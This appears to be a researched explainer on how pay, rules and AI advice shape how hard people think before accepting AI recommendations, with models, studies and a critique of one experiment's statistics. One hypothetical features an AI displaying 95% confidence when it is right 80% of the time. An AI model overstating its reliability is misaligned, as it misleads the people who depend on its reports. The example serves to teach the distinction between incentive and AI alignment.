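# Incentives and thinking effort when people decide with AI advice

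## What it means to divide thinking between a person and an AI

A person who gets advice from an AI still has to choose how much to think before acting on it. A radiologist can study a scan for as long as she would without the software's reading, or she can glance at the scan and sign off on that reading. Thinking takes time and attention, and whoever set up the work usually does not pay for it. Economists, computer scientists and psychologists study how people make this choice and how pay, rules and the AI itself affect it. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) single out medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation as worrying cases, because caseloads are large, time is short and pay may not reflect what independent judgment is worth.

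For example, a reviewer at a social media platform might rule on posts that users have reported. An AI reads each post first and proposes a label, "keep" or "remove", along with the probability that the label is right. The reviewer can accept the label with one click, or she can work the case out herself by reading the thread, looking up the rule and finding out what an unfamiliar slang word means. The platform sees the label she submits and, for some posts, later learns whether it was right, but it does not see how hard she thought. Much real labelling works this way. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) describes annotation services where a model supplies a "pre-label" and people verify or correct it.

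The designer is whoever sets the pay, the AI and the rules of the joint decision. Here that is the platform, which wants correct labels at low cost. The reviewer wants to earn her wage without exhausting herself. She may also want things that no contract mentions, such as treating users fairly or learning the rules well enough to get a better job.

An AI earns no wage and does not tire, so it "wants" things only in a loose sense. Its advice follows from whatever its training rewarded, which might be accuracy or how often reviewers click "accept". Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, point out that people find it hard to communicate their goals fully to an AI, that an AI takes on goals from several sources which can conflict, and that its provider has interests too. After Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recently got worse at complex engineering tasks, its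 creator Boris Cherny traced the decline to two design changes, which let the model choose how long to think and set its default effort to a middle level. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen read the changes as increasing the provider's profit at users' expense. But the changes also cut waiting times, which plenty of users like, so the case is better evidence that providers control how hard an AI works than of why they do it.

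### Two problems with the same symptom

Suppose a correct label on a post is worth £1 to the platform, and the AI's label has an 80% chance of being right. The reviewer would be right 90% of the time if she worked the case out herself, which would cost her the equivalent of 5p in time and concentration. The extra ten percentage points of accuracy are worth 10p to the platform, so the effort is worth making overall. But the platform pays her only 4p per correct label, which makes the extra accuracy worth 0.4p to her, so she accepts the AI's label.

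The problem here is that the platform's pay and rules don't align incentives. The person made no error of judgment, and the 80% the AI displayed was accurate. Incentive alignment means arranging pay and rules so that the effort a person finds worthwhile is the effort the designer wants.

Now suppose the reviewer receives the full £1 for each correct label, so she bears the full consequences of her choice. (No platform would pay this much, since it would keep nothing for itself.) The AI displays 95% on the same post, but its true chance of being right is still 80%. Working the case out would cost her 5p and give her a 90% chance of being right, which looks worse than the AI's 95%, so she accepts its advice again. Accepting yields 80p on average, while doing the work would have yielded 85p after the 5p cost. The misleading advice has therefore cost her 5p, even though her incentives are perfect.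 AI alignment, in the sense used here, means making the AI's advice serve the goals of the people it advises.

Both failures lead to the same click, but fixing one does not fix the other. Higher pay will not help a reviewer who wrongly believes the AI is 95% accurate, and giving the true figure of 80% will not change what a reviewer does if they earn only 4p.

AI alignment can also fail when the AI gives no false numbers. A trainee might take a labeling job to learn the platform's rules. If she accepts the AI's accurate, honest labels all day, the platform gets exactly what it pays for, but she learns very little. The advice serves her wish to save effort but not her goal of learning the rules.

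### Effort that the designer cannot see

Effort here means thinking, checking or searching that a person does before deciding and that has some downside for them, not necessarily a financial one. It may tire them, or take time in which they could have finished other cases.

Economists use the term "moral hazard" for the problem that arises when one party does the work, another benefits from the result, and the second cannot observe what the first did. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, set out the standard model, in which a "principal" (the designer) can pay an "agent" (the worker) only according to outcomes. In their worked example, the agent has three options. Idling costs the agent nothing and produces nothing. Moderate work costs 1 and produces a result equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. Hard work costs 2 and produces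 a result worth 7 with probability 5/6 and worth 1 otherwise.

If the principal pays 1 for the lesser result and 3 for the better one, the agent nets 1 on average from moderate work and only two-thirds from hard work. The agent therefore chooses moderate work, and the principal's profit is 2. If the principal stops paying for the lesser result but still pays 3 for the better one, the agent nets one half on average from either kind of work. The model assumes that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers, so the agent works hard and profit rises to 3.5. Removing the payment for the lesser result increases effort because the agent is now paid only for the better result, which hard work makes more likely.

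The platform would like to do the same, but a correct label is weak evidence of effort when the AI would have supplied it anyway. Suppose the AI is right on 95% of posts. A reviewer who accepts everything without looking gets 95 labels in 100 right. A diligent colleague who corrects four in five of the AI's mistakes, and changes none of its correct labels, gets 99 right. If the platform audits 20 posts from each, the first reviewer has about a 36% chance of a perfect score.

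### Relying too much and too little

Overreliance means accepting AI advice when one's own judgment is more likely to be right. Underreliance means rejecting the advice when the AI is more likely to be right. A reviewer who accepts a label that turns out to be wrong has therefore not overrelied if she would be wrong more often than the AI when judging such labels herself.

Some of the oldest evidence on overreliance comes from aviation research. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka had 80 undergraduates fly a simulated aircraft, keeping a joystick on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and made recommendations that the instruments contradicted on six others. The experimenters told participants that the aid was fallible and the instruments were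 never wrong. On average, people with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for people without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations.

The group with the aid did better overall despite overrelying on it, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the group without it.

Researchers disagree about why people defer in this way. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two explanations. People may use the machine's cue as a shortcut that spares them the work of looking, or they may trust the machine more than it deserves. Overtrust does not fit Skitka's participants well, since they guessed that the aid was about 82% reliable when it was 94% reliable. The effort-saving explanation also has a difficulty. The participants reported trying as hard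 as the others, and if they saved any attention, it did not make their joystick tracking better than the others'. They were also students earning course credit, whose situation is very different from that of a pilot or a paid reviewer.

The dispute affects what a designer should do. Jovchevski and colleagues separate people who never consult the contrary evidence from people who see it and follow the machine anyway. Paying people more to check could plausibly help the first group. The second group has already looked at the evidence and so saves little effort by deferring, which means they probably need a different remedy.

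Underreliance has its own literature, under the name algorithm aversion. Jovchevski and colleagues note that people discount an algorithm after watching it make mistakes, even when it demonstrably outperforms them.

### When two judgments beat one

The usual argument for keeping a person in the decision is complementarity, which means that the person and the AI make mistakes on different cases, so together they can do better than either alone. Suppose the AI and a human reviewer each misjudge 10 of 100 posts. If they misjudge the same 10, no way of choosing between their answers helps. If they have no errors in common, a reviewer who always knew whose answer to use would get all 100 right.

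Knowing whose answer to use is the hard part of dividing thinking between a person and an AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The second figure rests on only 171 effects, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, with fairly small human audits. The group's earlier meta-analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, found the same pattern.

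That average may partly reflect how researchers run these experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 studies in the earlier meta-analysis and found that only 10 told participants whether their answers were right. A reviewer who never finds out whether her labels were right can hardly learn when to trust the AI. Joint performance tended to be better in the 10 studies that gave feedback, but the evidence was tentative and none of the studies deliberately varied feedback.

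A displayed probability is meant to help with this, but it helps only if the AI is calibrated, meaning that cases it marks 70% likely turn out true 70% of the time. Calibration alone isn't enough, however. An AI that is right on 90% of posts and displays 90% on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help the reviewer decide which posts to spend her time on.

### Why more thinking is not the goal

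Whether clicking without examining the case is a failure depends on the measure. Decision quality is the expected payoff of the final decision. Net value is that payoff minus the cost of the effort behind it, whoever bears the cost. The table shows both measures for the reviewer. Working a case out always costs her 5p, and when she does, she submits her own answer.

| Post | AI right | Reviewer right | Worth of a correct label | Change in decision quality if she works it out | Change in net value |
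|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful, many readers | 80% | 90% | £1 | +10p | +5p |
| Doubtful, few readers | 80% | 90% | 20p | +2p | −3p |
| A kind the AI handles well | 97% | 90% | £1 | −7p | −12p |

Her effort is worthwhile only on the first post. On the last one, her work makes the label worse, so she underrelies on the AI and spends effort doing so. On the middle one, accepting the AI's label counts as overreliance because she would have been more accurate herself, but it is still the right choice because the gain in accuracy isn't worth the effort. An experiment that measures only accuracy will count that choice as a mistake.

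The evidence on teams also supports this. Berger and colleagues report that, in the earlier meta-analysis, people and AI together did better than people alone when people were the stronger party, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues found better joint results in experiments that gave some parts of the task to the person and others to the AI. They treat that finding as exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

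### Where the ideas come from

This subject draws on three bodies of work. Principal-agent theory, which Dütting and colleagues trace to Holmström (1979) and to Grossman and Hart (1983), supplies the designer and the hidden effort. Rational inattention supplies a person who chooses how much to think. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) modelled people whose actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of limited capacity. In a later form, reviewed in *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021), a person maximises expected payoff minus the cost of information, which is net value as defined above. Such a person makes mistakes, but fewer as the stakes rise or paying attention gets easier. Research on automation bias, starting with the 1990s cockpit studies of Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues, has observed that people with a good but fallible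 machine stop looking at their instruments.

### What the designer can change

The platform has six levers.

- It can change the pay, for instance by adding a bonus for cases that the reviewer works out correctly herself, which Holstein and colleagues tried on 180 participants.
- Hidden test cases are posts with a known answer on which the platform deliberately displays a wrong AI label, rewarding the reviewer who catches it.
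- The information on her screen is also the platform's choice: the AI's label, its probability, an explanation, or nothing at all.
- Automation takes some posts away from her altogether and leaves the AI to settle them.
- A more accurate AI gives better advice, and it also weakens her reason to check.
- Authority is the right to decide, which the platform can leave with the reviewer or give to the AI when the two disagree.

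## When accepting the AI's answer is the rational choice

A reviewer who accepts an AI's answer without checking it may be acting rationally, given how she is paid. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) introduced the model usually used to work out when this is so. Its purpose was to train AI systems for the benefit of the person and the AI together. Holstein and colleagues later adapted the model to study pay.

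In the model, the AI shows a person its answer and the probability that the answer is right. She can then accept, which means submitting the AI's answer, or solve, which means ignoring it and working the case out herself. She gains γ for a right answer and loses β for a wrong one. Solving also takes time and concentration, which reduce her payoff by λ whether or not she gets the answer right.

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
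|---|---|---|
| Accept | γ | −β |
| Solve | γ − λ | −β − λ |

Write P_AI for the AI's chance of being right and P_H for the person's chance if she solves. Her average payoffs are then:

Accept: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β = P_AI × (γ + β) − β

Solve: P_H × (γ + β) − β − λ

The lone β appears in both lines and cancels. Dividing what remains by γ + β gives the condition under which accepting is at least as good as solving:

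P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

She is better off by γ + β if she is right than if she is wrong. Only the sum matters for this choice, so a 6p reward with no penalty has the same effect as a 2p reward with a 4p penalty.

In the baseline condition of Holstein and colleagues' experiment, people earned £0.06 for each image they classified correctly and lost nothing for mistakes. Suppose a reviewer works on those terms, is right 70% of the time when she solves the image herself, and finds that solving costs her the equivalent of 1p. Then λ/(γ + β) is one sixth, or about 17 percentage points, so she does best to accept the answer of any AI that is right more than about 53% of the time. If the AI is right 55% of the time, accepting earns her 3.3p on average, while solving earns her 4.2p minus the 1p of effort, or 3.2p. She therefore accepts without misjudging anything, but this is still overreliance because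 the label is 15 percentage points less likely to be right than if she had done the work.

The people in that baseline condition behaved roughly as the rule implies. They had five minutes for 30 distorted photographs, so spending longer on one left less time for the others. They accepted the AI's label on 73% of the images where the AI tended to do better than people, 49% where the two did about equally well, and 22% where people tended to do better. However, the researchers did not measure each person's λ, so we can't tell from these figures whether people switched at the right point.

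### Whether this is a misalignment

Holstein and colleagues call the term λ/(γ + β) a structural misalignment. They write that it shrinks as the stakes rise or the effort gets easier, but "vanishes only when λ = 0". That is correct if accuracy is the only goal. But in Bansal and colleagues' version, the same kind of threshold is the best policy, because the payoff they want to maximise already subtracts the effort of solving the task. A designer therefore has to decide whether the person's effort should count in the payoff.

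Neither paper works out what follows if effort counts as a real cost but the designer has more at stake than the person does. The following extension of their model does so. Let S be what a right rather than a wrong answer is worth to the designer. Solving raises the chance of a right answer by P_H − P_AI, which is worth S × (P_H − P_AI), and it costs λ. Net value is therefore highest if the person accepts whenever

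P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/S

Call this the efficient threshold. The distortion is the distance between it and the threshold the person actually uses:

λ × (1/(γ + β) − 1/S)

The misalignment is zero whenever γ + β equals S, however large λ is. So it disappears when the person's pay reflects the full stakes, even if thinking takes effort.

If a correct label is worth £1 to the platform, the efficient threshold for the reviewer above is 69%. Her 6p reward leads her to accept an AI that is right 75% of the time and to solve the case herself if the AI is right less than 53% of the time. Both choices are efficient, even though other means might improve accuracy in the first case. The harm comes when the AI's chance of being right is between 53% and 69%, because she accepts its answer when she should solve the case. If a correct label is worth only 6p to the platform, there are no such cases. If it is worth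 3p, the efficient threshold falls to about 37%, and she works too much because she solves cases where the gain in accuracy isn't worth her effort.

The platform can set γ + β equal to S without paying the reviewer the whole value of each label. It could pay 6p for a right answer, charge 94p for a wrong one, and add a fixed fee per post, which doesn't affect the comparison because the reviewer gets it either way. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time would lose 4p per post on average before the fee, so the fee would have to cover that loss and her effort. But few people would take a job in which one unlucky afternoon could wipe out a week's earnings, and a platform usually can't collect fines from its workers.

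How much the criticism matters depends on the stakes. Suppose a missed diagnosis does £10,000 of harm and a closer look at the scan costs £10 of a radiologist's time. Then λ/S is a tenth of a percentage point, the efficient threshold is practically P_H, and almost any overreliance is a real loss. Holstein and colleagues' reading is close to right for work like this, but much less convincing for routine image labelling, where a correct label is worth little.

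### What the model leaves out

The rule requires the person to know P_AI and P_H for each case. Bansal and colleagues assume that she is equally accurate on every case and that she correctly trusts the probability the AI displays. But reviewers find some posts much harder than others and often can't tell which. Someone who overrates her own judgment will also solve cases herself that she should have left to the AI. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that λ and P_H are subjective and hard to observe.

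People also misjudge λ. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered studies with 2,691 people on short tasks such as adding 27 and 56. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and other people did them. The predicted saving was 55.7 seconds per task, but the actual saving was 7.5 seconds. On the easier tasks, the chatbot made people about 10 seconds slower because they had to write a prompt and read the reply. Using the chatbot did reduce mental effort, but by less than predicted (0.62 points rather than 0.90 on a seven-point scale).

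A person acts on what she believes her λ is. If the reviewer who puts the cost of solving at 1p were wrong by the same factor as the people predicting time savings, her true cost would be about 0.13p and her best threshold would be 68% instead of 53%. She would accept many labels that, even on her own pay, she should have worked out herself. Her error is probably smaller, since the AI's label is already on her screen and accepting it really does take only a click. Experience may not correct such errors. Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do their first two tasks either with AI or alone. Those who started with AI chose it for 44.5% of later easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who started alone.

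The model's biggest simplification is probably that the person can only accept the AI's answer or start again. Checking an answer often takes less effort than producing one. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) describes a model in which the person chooses how deeply to check and redoes the task only if she finds an error. A shallow check catches obvious errors, while a deeper one might mean consulting an expert or redoing the calculation.

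Adding such an option changes the reviewer's best choice. Take the AI that is right 55% of the time, and suppose a quick look costs her 0.2p, reveals half of the AI's wrong labels and never makes her doubt a correct one. She then has to solve 22.5% of the posts, so her average cost is about 0.43p per post. Almost 71% of her labels are right, slightly more than if she had solved every post, and she nets 3.8p per post, compared with 3.3p for accepting and 3.2p for solving. This assumes that she is still right 70% of the time on posts the AI got wrong, which is optimistic if the posts the AI gets wrong are also harder for her. So a designer who can't afford to pay for solving every post may still get useful checking by making the AI's errors easier to spot.

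### Whether people respond to the cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known test of this idea. Across five studies, 731 people tried to pick a maze's true exit from four candidates, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In pilot tests, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted. This common measure, unlike the definition used so far, also counts cases where the person would have been wrong without the AI.

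When the AI gave only its suggestion, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in small ones, as expected if bigger mazes take more effort to solve. The researchers then had the AI draw its proposed path on the maze. If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could check it by following the line. With the drawing, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions in the largest mazes, where checking without it was laborious, but it made no clear difference in the smaller ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") are much harder to follow than a line, and people accepted more wrong suggestions with them than with the drawn path. In one condition with only 15 people, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion.

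These results fit the cost-benefit account well, but the maze task favours it because an explanation can make an error visible at a glance. Few real tasks allow this. For example, checking an explanation of why a scan shows a tumour may take as long as checking the scan itself.

The maze studies also show that γ can't consist only of money. In the experiments on difficulty and explanations, participants got a flat $4 whether or not they were right. Someone who cared only about pay would have accepted every suggestion, no matter how easy it was to check. Participants presumably had other reasons to get the answer right, such as pride or the worry that the researchers would reject careless work.

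### Whether people respond to higher stakes

In their fourth study, Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 114 people large mazes and paid them $0.01 per correct answer in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the pay was higher. The effect was 0.93 on the statistical model's scale, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 1.46. Drawing the path had an effect of 2.47 in the same study. Making the suggestions easier to check therefore seems to have had a larger effect than multiplying the pay by fifty, though the comparison is rough because the two estimates come from separate models.

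In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of chatbot users, 38% said they always verify the chatbot's answers and 51% said they do so selectively, with some citing the importance of the task as a reason. People's behavior in experiments looks less careful.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles in which the intuitive answer tends to be wrong, along with a chatbot that people could choose to consult. They had secretly instructed the chatbot to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, compared with having no chatbot, accuracy was 25 points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

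Their third experiment, with 450 people, added incentives and feedback. One group earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and found out after every puzzle whether they had been right. The other group got neither. Among people who consulted the chatbot on a puzzle where it was wrong, 42.3% of the group with incentives and feedback rejected its answer, compared with 20.0% of the other group. The group with incentives and feedback also followed the chatbot's correct answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they weren't simply more suspicious of it.

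So people do respond to incentives and feedback, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Shaw and Nave emphasise that regular users of the chatbot remained about 44 points more accurate when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with about 50 points without the incentives and feedback. They take this as evidence that surrender persists. But a person who can't solve a puzzle and sensibly trusts the chatbot would show such a gap too, so the gap doesn't distinguish surrender from a reasonable bet. The design also can't separate the effect of money, which raises γ, from that of feedback, which teaches people about P_AI and P_H. With only about seven puzzles each, people had little time to learn from the feedback.

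Their experiment on time pressure is harder to reconcile with the simple rule. A 30-second limit should make solving a puzzle more demanding, and without the chatbot, people's accuracy did fall from 46.9% to 32.6%. Both changes lower the threshold for accepting the chatbot's answer, yet people consulted it no more often (49.9% of the time with the limit and 53.9% without it) and were no more likely to follow its wrong answers. This may be because typing a question and reading the reply also take time, so the limit made both options more demanding.

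*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) offers clearer evidence about the effect of money, because its experiments varied payment without adding feedback. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In one experiment with 812 people, half of the participants gained $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. These stakes reduced the average number of requests for AI advice from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six, and the share of questions that people with access to the AI got right rose from 10% to 17%.

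That was still far below the 33% that people facing the same stakes got right without the AI. People with the AI also lost more because they declined only 2% of the questions, compared with 21% for people without it. These averages imply a loss of about 6.4 cents per question with the AI and 1.3 cents without it.

Under these payments, answering is worthwhile only for someone who has a better than even chance of being right. People with the AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, so answering made sense given what they believed. Their beliefs were wrong, and higher pay alone doesn't correct them. But an AI that fails on nearly every question is very unusual, and people may have trusted this one because other chatbots had been reliable. The experiment therefore shows how badly people can do when they trust an AI they shouldn't, but it doesn't measure how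 often that happens.

### Why higher stakes sometimes fail

Raising γ + β has a limited effect even in the model. As the stakes grow, λ/(γ + β) shrinks towards zero and the threshold rises towards P_H but never exceeds it. Someone who believes the AI is more accurate than she is will accept its answer at any rate of pay. Higher stakes should therefore reduce overreliance in tasks where effort makes people better than the AI, and have little effect in others.

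Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, gave 302 people a less promising kind of task, telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, which people do correctly only about 55% of the time. Each person made a judgment, saw the AI's advice, and then decided. Every right answer earned $0.50, and in one condition every wrong answer also cost $0.80, which raised γ + β from $0.50 to $1.30. The penalty did not improve people's use of the advice. When the AI gave no explanations, people facing the penalty were about 6% less likely to stick with a correct first judgment that the AI contradicted, although the regressions did not identify the type of pressure as a predictor of this outcome.

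Participants had already worked out their own answers when the AI's advice arrived, so keeping them took no further effort. The threshold for accepting the AI's answer at that point is P_H, and the penalty could change the final decision only by making people reconsider.

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) found that higher stakes can be associated with more overreliance on AI. The 52 people in the analysis diagnosed a made-up disease from images of imaginary creatures, with advice from an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. One group expected a £1.50 bonus and read that the disease was mild, while the other expected £4.50 and read that it was life-threatening. The high-stakes group took longer to decide but was no more accurate, and it accepted more of the AI's mistakes.

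This counts against the simple claim that people who try harder rely on AI more wisely. It is weaker evidence against the threshold rule, because the bonus depended on overall accuracy and the two groups had different targets. The high-stakes group was paid no bonus below 75% accuracy and the full bonus only at 90%, while the low-stakes group was paid no bonus below 60% and the full bonus at 75%. A person in the high-stakes group who expected to score around 70%, the score from copying the AI, had no financial reason to aim for 72%. In the low-stakes group, the same improvement would have raised the bonus. Both groups also rated the importance of the diagnoses at a median of 5 out of 5, so it isn't clear that the larger bonus and the frightening description made people care more about being right.

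## Paying people a bonus for deciding on their own

Paying more for every right answer is an expensive way to get people to think, because the platform also pays more when they accept a right answer from the AI. Holstein and colleagues proposed a bonus, θ, that a person earns only by choosing to solve a case herself and getting it right.

### How large the bonus should be

The bonus leaves the payoff from accepting unchanged. The average payoff from solving becomes:

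Solve: P_H × (γ + θ + β) − β − λ

Accepting is then at least as good as solving when

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ)/(γ + β)

The term θ × P_H − λ is her expected bonus minus the effort of earning it. When θ = λ/P_H, the term is zero and the threshold is P_H.

For the reviewer with a 6p reward, a P_H of 70% and a λ of 1p, the formula gives a bonus of about 1.43p. She collects it on 70% of the posts she solves, so it averages 1p per post, which offsets her effort. Her threshold rises from 53% to 70%, so she now solves a post whenever she is more likely than the AI to be right.

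This rule maximises accuracy, not net value. If a correct label is worth only 6p to the platform and the AI is right 60% of the time, solving adds ten percentage points of accuracy, worth 0.6p, and costs 1p of effort. The reviewer with the 1.43p bonus solves the post anyway. The efficient threshold is P_H − λ/S, where S is the designer's stake, and a smaller bonus is enough to reach it:

θ = (λ/P_H) × (1 − (γ + β)/S)

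For a label worth 6p, this bonus is zero because her ordinary pay already reflects the full stakes. For a label worth £1, it is 1.34p, so the accuracy rule is almost right in that case. The bonus is also far cheaper than raising the reward, because the platform would have to make γ + β equal to £1 to get the same threshold from the reward alone.

The low price depends on the platform knowing λ and P_H, which vary from post to post. A flat bonus of 2p would raise this reviewer's threshold to about 77%. She would then solve posts on which the AI is right 75% of the time and she is right 70% of the time, so the bonus would lower the platform's accuracy. The rule also assumes that the platform can tell whether she solved the post, but it only sees which button she clicked.

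### The experiment

Holstein and colleagues tested the idea on 180 people from Prolific, a website that recruits participants for paid studies, and assigned 60 to each of three pay schemes. Everyone had five minutes to sort the 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, people saw the AI's answer and its confidence, shown as very low, low, high or very high. They could accept the answer or move to a second screen and classify the image themselves.

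The researchers chose ten images on which people and the AI tended to do about equally well, ten on which the AI tended to do better, and ten on which people tended to do better. They judged how hard an image was for people by how much six earlier annotators had disagreed about it.

All three schemes paid £1 for taking part and up to £1.80 for performance.

| | Reward for a right answer | Bonus for solving correctly | Images with a bonus |
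|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6p | none | none |
| Static | 3p | 3p | all 30 |
| Dynamic | 3p | 6p | the 15 with AI confidence below 50% |

The dynamic bonus depends on the AI's confidence because a designer can see it without knowing the right answer or how good the person is at the task. The researchers had calibrated the confidence scores beforehand. Participants saw an on-screen notice whenever a bonus was available.

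The bonus schemes also halved the reward for accepting a correct answer. So the experiment compares three ways of dividing the same maximum payment, and can't show what would happen if a platform added a bonus to its existing pay.

| | Baseline | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accepted, where the AI did better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Accepted, where people did better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
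| Right answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers, where the AI did better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Right answers, where people did better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed, out of 30 | 25.35 | 26.93 | 23.63 |

Both bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI's answer. In the dynamic arm, people accepted it on 10.1% of the images with a bonus and 45.2% of those without, so they clearly noticed which images carried a bonus. But both bonuses also reduced acceptance on the images where the AI did better, which Holstein and colleagues count as underreliance.

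The researchers interpret their results to mean that a static bonus misdirects effort, while a dynamic one directs it to where it helps. As they expected, the largest gain in accuracy was on the images where people did better than the AI. However, what people did after clicking "solve" and how the researchers tested the differences in accuracy both complicate this interpretation.

### Copying the AI to collect the bonus

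The experiment paid the bonus for any right answer submitted through the "solve" screen, even if it matched the AI's. A participant could look at the AI's answer, click "solve", enter the same answer and, if it was right, collect the bonus without thinking about the image. If k is the effort of the extra click in money terms, copying is better for the participant than accepting whenever the AI's chance of being right (P_AI) times the bonus (θ) is greater than k. With a 3p bonus and an AI that is right half the time, copying earns an extra 1.5p on average, which is a lot for one click.

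Holstein and colleagues overlooked this option when they calculated the static bonus. They chose 3p so that always accepting and always solving would pay the same. Someone who accepted all 30 answers would get about 15 right and earn 45p. Someone who solved every image honestly would need about 20 seconds for each, finish 15, get 7.5 right and also earn 45p, at 6p per correct answer. But someone who copied all 30 answers through the "solve" screen would earn 90p if they were quick enough.

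Even without copying, the model predicts that the reviewer would never accept in the static arm. With λ at 1p and P_H at 70%, her threshold is 0.70 + (3 × 0.70 − 1)/3, or about 1.07. The AI's probability of being right cannot exceed 1, so she would solve every image herself, even those where the AI is almost certainly right. The 3p bonus is about twice the recommended amount for her under the rule θ = λ/P_H.

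If people can copy the AI's answer, the static arm offers them 6p for a right answer however they reach it. Apart from the effort of a click, these are almost the same terms as in the baseline arm. When they would have accepted the AI's answer in the baseline arm, they now copy it, and the platform gets the same label. So a static bonus of this kind should change which button people press but have little effect on accuracy.

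The results fit this prediction quite well. On the images where the AI did better, acceptance fell from 73.4% in the baseline arm to 29.7% in the static arm. Accuracy on these images was slightly higher in the static arm, although people find them hard and should have done worse if they were really working on their own. Participants' speed also suggests that they were not. People in the static arm chose "solve" for most of their images but finished about 27 in five minutes, or one every 11 seconds, while the researchers had expected honest solving to take 20 seconds per image. Some participants also said they chose "solve" to collect the bonus when they already agreed with the AI.

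Holstein and colleagues measured copying by how often people chose to solve an image and then submitted the AI's answer. This rate was 45% in the static arm, 32% in the dynamic arm and 17% in the baseline arm, according to the appendix. These figures overstate copying, because someone who works honestly will often reach the same answer as the AI, especially on images where the AI is right. The baseline arm had no bonus to collect, so its 17% must be mostly honest agreement or second thoughts. People who solve more images will also agree with the AI on more of them, even if nobody copies.

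Copying has a lower expected payoff in the dynamic arm because the bonus applies only where the AI is probably wrong. Suppose the AI is right on 37.5% of such images, the researchers' target for the "low" confidence group. Accepting then earns the reviewer 1.1p on average and copying earns 3.4p, but solving the image herself earns the most, 5.3p after accounting for her effort.

This suggests that the dynamic arm may not have needed a bonus for independence. With copying allowed, it pays 9p for a right answer when the AI is unsure and 3p when the AI is confident. A platform could announce those two rates and ignore who solved what. Reviewers would have nearly the same reasons to think and no reason to pretend, but the experiment didn't test this.

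### How solid the accuracy gain is

Accuracy was 65.3% in the dynamic arm and 64.3% in the baseline, a difference of one percentage point. Holstein and colleagues report a t-statistic of 5.04 for this difference (p < 0.001). A t-statistic is a difference divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 conventionally count as significant. They also report an effect size, d, of 0.087, so the difference is less than a tenth of the standard deviation between people.

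Those two numbers are inconsistent for a study of this size. With n people in each of two groups, t is approximately d × √(n/2). For 60 people per group, this gives about 0.48, which is a tenth of the reported value and far from significant. A t-statistic of 5.04 with this effect size would require about 6,700 people per group.

The appendix contains a likely explanation. People completed different numbers of images, so the researchers gave more weight to those whose scores were more precise. Each person's weight was n/(p(1 − p)), where n is now the number of images completed and p is the person's score. Someone who completes 25 images and gets 64% right has a weight of about 109. Sixty such people have a total weight of about 6,500, very close to the sample size implied by the reported t-statistic. The tests therefore seem to have treated the sum of the weights as the number of participants.

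This is an easy mistake to make with standard software. The weighted t-test in statsmodels, a Python statistics library, assumes that the weights add up to the sample size, according to the library's documentation. Holstein and colleagues don't name the software they used, so the exact cause is a guess. But the result can't be right whatever the cause. Even if each of the roughly 1,500 answers in each arm counted as an independent observation, a difference of one percentage point would produce a test statistic of only about 0.6.

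Recalculating the other comparisons from the reported effect sizes and 60 people per arm gives the following approximate values.

| Comparison with the baseline | Reported t | Recalculated t |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance, static | −133.5 | −8.7 |
| Acceptance, dynamic | −97.1 | −7.3 |
| Matching the AI after choosing "solve", static | 42.8 | 9.2 |
| Accuracy, static | −6.0 | −0.6 |
| Accuracy, dynamic | 5.0 | 0.5 |
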